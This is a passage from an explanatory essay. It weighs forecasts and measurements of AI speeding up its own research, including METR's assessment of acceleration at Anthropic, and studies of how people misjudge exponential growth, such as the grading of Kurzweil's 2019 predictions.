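Other critics focused on the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected to a curve in which each doubling of the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio, as in Yudkowsky's series but more slowly, and the curve reaches infinity after ten times the duration of the first doubling, almost regardless of how long the tasks are at the start.

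In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues released a new model that calculates the speed-up from the automation of coding, the computing power available for experiments and the AIs' research taste (how well they choose what to try). Ideas get harder to find in this model, so the loop can accelerate or fade depending on how quickly taste improves. The model initially put the full automation of coding a few years later than their previous model did. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they have since moved their dates earlier again, after new evidence this November.

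In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI fully automates research on its own software. They draw uncertain quantities, such as r and the initial speed-up, from wide ranges, which gives probabilities instead of a single path. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than 3 years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than 10.

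A simpler calculation gives some idea of why the second figure is so much lower. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months at the human pace, λ is 0.75, and the supply of chips stays fixed. The table gives the years of software progress made in the first calendar year after automation:

| Returns to research effort (r) | Initial multiplier of 2 | Initial multiplier of 3 | Initial multiplier of 5 |
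|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 2.6 | 4.7 | infinite after 11.5 months |

Even a fading loop can produce three years of progress in one if the initial jump is large enough. Ten years in one takes either a very large jump or strong feedback that continues for many doublings. The calculation becomes unstable when r is above 1. As the bottom-right cell shows, a modest change in the initial multiplier then turns less than five years of progress into infinity. Davidson and Houlden avoid infinite results by limiting how far software can improve.

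### How strong is the loop now?

Developers are already using AI to improve AI, so we can look for signs of the loop before anyone fully automates the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

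1. The returns to research effort, r, which they put at about 1.
2. The increase in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score.
3. The number of points AI gains when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. For a recent comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. If AI made researchers no faster at the start of that period and four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, each point added about 9%.

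On those figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. But by the earlier calculation, even a true fourfold gain for researchers would raise total research effort by only about 60%. Each point would then have added only 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. However, the average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the possible bottlenecks might make an acceleration fizzle out, but that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

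In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He points to OpenAI's figures on its own research, where models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The models could handle tasks of up to about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate, whereas on METR's coding benchmark Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of up to three hours at the same rate. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but doubts that this explains such a large gap.

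Naam adds in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He also questions how much millions of extra copies would help. In the tests he reviews, gains diminish quickly as agents are added to a hard problem, with each tenfold increase in their number adding the same amount or less. If research works that way, λ falls towards zero as the number of copies grows, and the loop eventually fades unless β is also zero.

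These are good reasons to doubt that a company could hand its research over to AI today, but weaker reasons to doubt the loop, which doesn't require AI to work alone. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips a company has, and it doesn't measure whether researchers choose better experiments.

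Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. It also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Persistence and the ability to combine ideas from different areas are useful in both fields. But software can check a proof completely, while an idea for training a model may work in a small test and fail in a large one.

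### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own version of the capabilities index. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

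A doubled pace does not mean that the loop sustains itself. Suppose that each unit of progress from people and new chips makes AI useful enough to add another half a unit, which then adds a quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2,

so progress settles at twice its former pace and stays there. In general, a loop of strength x, where x is the product of the three numbers above, multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x) as long as x is below 1. METR's results depend heavily on the method, and each one implies a different strength:

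| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 times | 0.09 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| Highest result | 2.9 times | 0.66 |

The main estimate is close to the value of about 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and the lowest is close to the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's view. But the formula assumes that the pace has settled and that AI caused all of the increase. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through 1.9 on its way up, so one year of faster progress can't rule out such a loop.

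The measurements have other weaknesses. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic's index may also favour coding. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared it with Epoch's index earlier this year. Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but about on trend on Epoch's.

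Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question they most want answered.

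Employees gave much higher figures than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Even so, the report surprised several forecasters. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

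METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. If that is right, a small increase in the strength of the loop could speed up progress a great deal. Progress settles at twice its original pace when the strength is 0.5, four times at 0.75, and ten times at 0.9, which is still too weak for the loop to sustain itself.

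## Do these pictures help people understand and foresee?

Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress is one of the best-known figures in futurism, yet the Long Now Foundation misstated it by a factor of nearly a thousand. A picture is vivid if people can easily imagine and remember it, and accurate if it gives them the right expectations, for example about how long a government would have to respond to a new weapon. Urban's man from 1750, who dies of shock, is very vivid, but someone could remember him for years without knowing whether the next shock of that size is ten years away or two hundred.

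People who use these pictures, including Kurzweil, often say we need them because human intuition can't cope with exponential growth. Psychologists have studied this weakness for fifty years, but almost never with AI as the example.

### How badly do people judge exponential growth?

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a few years of figures for a pollution index that grew about 2.7-fold a year from 1970, and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. If the growth continued, the index would reach e^10, or about 22,000. Nine out of ten guessed less than half of that.

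They found that a simple formula described the guesses well. If the true curve is e^(bx), people answer as if it were

α e^(βbx)

where α is about 1 and β is the share of the exponent that they take into account. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, report that β was typically below 0.2. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, but someone with a β of 0.2 expects the equivalent of two doublings, which multiply it by only 4. As the title suggests, showing people more of the series didn't help.

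Some of those low guesses may have been sensible. Many different curves can fit the same few numbers, and a person who thinks about real pollution might expect someone to act before it rises 150-fold in five years. The experiments show that people don't intuitively continue an exponential curve, but not necessarily that they forecast badly.

People extrapolate exponential growth better when it is shown as a decreasing series. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, inverted the series, as one might report land per person instead of people per square kilometre. About a quarter of the participants then extrapolated correctly. Urban's story also uses a decreasing series, because the gaps between his shocks keep shrinking. It may therefore be an unusually good way to make people feel acceleration, though it would work just as well if he had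 chosen the spans badly.

### Correcting the error

The pandemic let psychologists ask people about a real case of exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the error.

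In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, when cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their guesses and made them somewhat more supportive of social distancing. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who also had to write down an estimate for every third day along the way gave final figures 173% higher than those who forecast only the final number. They were also more willing to support a lockdown.

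Higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Lammers and colleagues mention that the United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March. Five more doublings would have made 6.4 million by the middle of April, but the country had recorded well under a million by then because the spread slowed as people stayed at home. Someone who had overcome the bias and applied the doubling rule perfectly would have forecast far too many cases. The rule was still useful because it showed what would happen if nobody acted.

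### Percentages, doublings and days

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a growth rate matters. They asked 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities to consider a country with 974 cases of a disease, where precautions could slow its spread. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, or 9% with precautions. Others read that cases doubled every three days, or every eight with precautions. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated the time until the country reached a million cases. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

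The table gives the median answers, with the share of people who erred towards slower growth or a smaller benefit in brackets:

| Question | Correct answer | Growth as a daily percentage | Growth as a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
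| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the disease | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times clearly helped. For fast growth, they raised the median guess from 15,000 to 256,000, only two doublings short. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's terms, β rose from about 0.4 to about 0.8. Asking students for a number of days helped even more. Their median answer for fast growth was 30 days, which is correct, although people might also say 30 days to mean "about a month". The correct median of 80 days for slow growth is harder to explain that way.

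Knowing about the bias seems to help much less. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the same experiment, reports that 83% of the students who saw percentages and 91% of those who saw doubling times thought most other participants would guess too low. They answered this at the end of the experiment, after most of them had guessed too low themselves. So warning readers that humans can't grasp exponentials probably does little to help them grasp exponentials. The three-sentence warning that worked for Lammers and colleagues also included the doubling time, which may explain part of its effect.

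### From days of infection to years of progress

It is unclear how much of this applies to the picture of a century in a decade. According to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020), Schonger and Sele suspect that wording has similar effects in finance, law and environmental policy, but they were suggesting a topic for further research.

The experiments give some reason to think that years of progress are a good unit. A listener who hears that progress doubles every decade has to work out the total, and will probably guess far too low. "A century in a decade" requires no compounding and gives the answer in units of time, which the Swiss students handled best. But a total doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Readers can't tell from "20,000 years" which doubling time Kurzweil used, or how much the total depends on it.

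The students also knew exactly what a million cases meant, whereas people can interpret "a century of progress" in very different ways. The experiments tested whether people could work out when something would happen, but with these pictures the harder problem is working out what will happen.

In the experiments, the growth rate was part of the question, but for AI there's no agreed curve to correct people towards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people not understanding exponential growth, and extends a seven-month doubling time to get AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. In the same month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's measurements and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They offered this as evidence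 that the exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. The UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of a four-month doubling time doesn't suggest a slowdown so far. Still, we can't tell from the psychology whether someone who expects less progress than the exponential implies is making Wagenaar and Sagaria's mistake or disagrees about the curve.

### Charts and clocks

Many people see growth extrapolated on a chart, and the choice of axis affects what they conclude. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended graphs of epidemics. They underestimated growth most when the epidemic was already advanced and the vertical axis was linear, as it is on Bostrom's chart of world output. Logarithmic axes, which Kurzweil prefers, turn an exponential into a straight line that is easy to extend. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that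 logarithmic axes make a graph harder to read, because people misread the small marks between the powers of ten. On one question, participants underestimated growth with a linear axis and overestimated it with a logarithmic one.

Geology teachers have the closest thing to a tested version of time compression. They often compress the Earth's 4.6 billion years into a 24-hour clock or the height of the Eiffel Tower. Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* that students who don't know how tall the Eiffel Tower is learn little from the comparison. They add that students may assume geological periods are equally long because the hours on a clock are.

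Resnick and colleagues tried a slower method with 107 students on an introductory course. One group marked their own lifetimes on a one-metre line, then used lines of the same length for an average human lifespan, American history, recorded history and so on, up to a tenth line for the whole history of the Earth. On each new line, they marked where all the earlier ones would begin. Recorded history fills the fourth line but takes up only about a thousandth of a millimetre of the last. These students understood the lengths of geological time better than a control group that did a conventional exercise on the ages of rock layers.

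If the same is true of technology, then readers should learn more from MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed calendar than from the phrase "a century in a decade", because the calendar moves a series of familiar events while keeping the scale fixed. A reader who doesn't know when the Cuban Missile Crisis happened would learn less from it. A teacher can correct a student's geological timeline because geologists know how old the Earth is, but nobody can correct a reader's picture of the technology of 2125 in the same way.

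### Tests with AI as the subject

No one appears to have tested either picture on the public or on officials. The nearest experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested wording. It surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Most read one of two versions of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

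The human-like wording had little or no effect on people's views about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, or the other topics in the survey. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. Amodei's "country of geniuses" uses human-like language, but it also makes a large claim about what AI will be able to do, so it probably has more in common with the warnings. But Hou and colleagues measured opinions after a single sitting. A text can change people's opinions about AI without improving their understanding of it, and the warnings would presumably have changed views whether or not they were correct.

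*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar survey at a book talk at Harvard in March. This survey also measured opinions, asking the audience about the size of the risk, their confidence and how much priority the problem deserved. People who go to a talk about AI risk aren't typical of the public. According to the paper, few researchers have studied how audiences change their minds after hearing such arguments.

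Researchers could test the pictures better by checking what people infer from them. They could give one group the compressed calendar and another a plain statement that research will go ten times faster, then ask both groups how many years of progress would happen during a four-year presidential term. They could also ask whether the description implies a mind cleverer than any human's, to learn how many readers wrongly think it does.

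### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

The people who make these pictures ought to understand them best, so we can also check how well they foresaw the future. In 1999, Kurzweil published detailed predictions for 2019. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later split them into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them. His instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were to take the statements in random order and rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers had to judge the statements against the world of 2019, before the pandemic, and ignore how obvious each prediction was. Thirty-four people submitted 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them graded all 105 statements.

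Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

That is much worse than his predictions for 2009, which an earlier group of graders had found about half right. But we have no other forecaster to compare him with, and 20 years is a long time. The 105 statements also aren't independent. All five that every grader called false concerned virtual reality or remote presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. If Armstrong had counted these as one prediction, Kurzweil would have scored a little better. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, about the earlier grading, makes this point and adds that a prediction worded "X is Y" could mean that X is always, usually or occasionally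 Y.

Kurzweil was better at predicting technical trends than at predicting how people would use the technology. In 1999 he expected massively parallel neural networks to take over much of the world's computing by 2019, which was a good guess but too early. He was right that computers would keep getting faster. But the realistic touch he predicted also requires gloves or suits that work and people who want to wear them, and faster processors don't provide those. He also expected most teaching to happen remotely. The technology was good enough by 2019, but most people preferred to meet in person, and that changed only when a pandemic came a few months later.

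Some readers of the results suggested that he was right about what would happen but too early with his dates, because many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, most of the 2019 list should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, most of it should be true in 2039. Either would be a respectable record for picturing future technology, but not for planning around it. Many of the predictions will also stay true once they come true, so his score will probably rise over time whichever explanation is right.

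More recent forecasters have often made the same kind of error. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, grades public predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated how far AI would advance. The compiler warns that people who expect impressive progress are more likely to make notable predictions. Even so, exponential growth bias would have led these people to underestimate progress. The bias may be common among students and online volunteers but rare among people who write about AI for a living.

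### When "imagine" becomes "expect"

The same list shows how easily a thought experiment turns into a dated forecast. Under the year 2035, it originally included Forethought's claim that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Forethought is the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. A reader asked where 2035 had come from, since the paper's decade begins only once AI is capable enough to transform research. The compiler said the passages asking readers to imagine a century of developments in ten years had been confusing. *2025 in AI predictions* now has a different Forethought quotation in its place, about how much further AI companies can scale up their training runs.

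The compiler was right that Forethought was making a forecast, but assumed that the ten years in the thought experiment were the next ten. The mistake is understandable. In its newsletter, Forethought asks readers to imagine the developments of 2125 arriving in ten years, and the next sentence is "This is in fact what we should expect to see." It then adds that the acceleration may well begin before 2030, which makes 2035 look like a reasonable end date.

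*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, had a similar problem because many readers took the year in its title as the predicted date. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than that when they published. A scenario needs specific dates to be vivid, but every specific detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

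MacAskill and Moorhouse intend their picture as both a thought experiment and a forecast, but they argue for the forecast separately, from the growth of AI research effort. Readers who find that argument weak can still use the compressed calendar to consider whether a court or a drug regulator could keep up. However gripping the calendar is, it isn't evidence that these events will happen, because it would read the same if AI never learned to do research.
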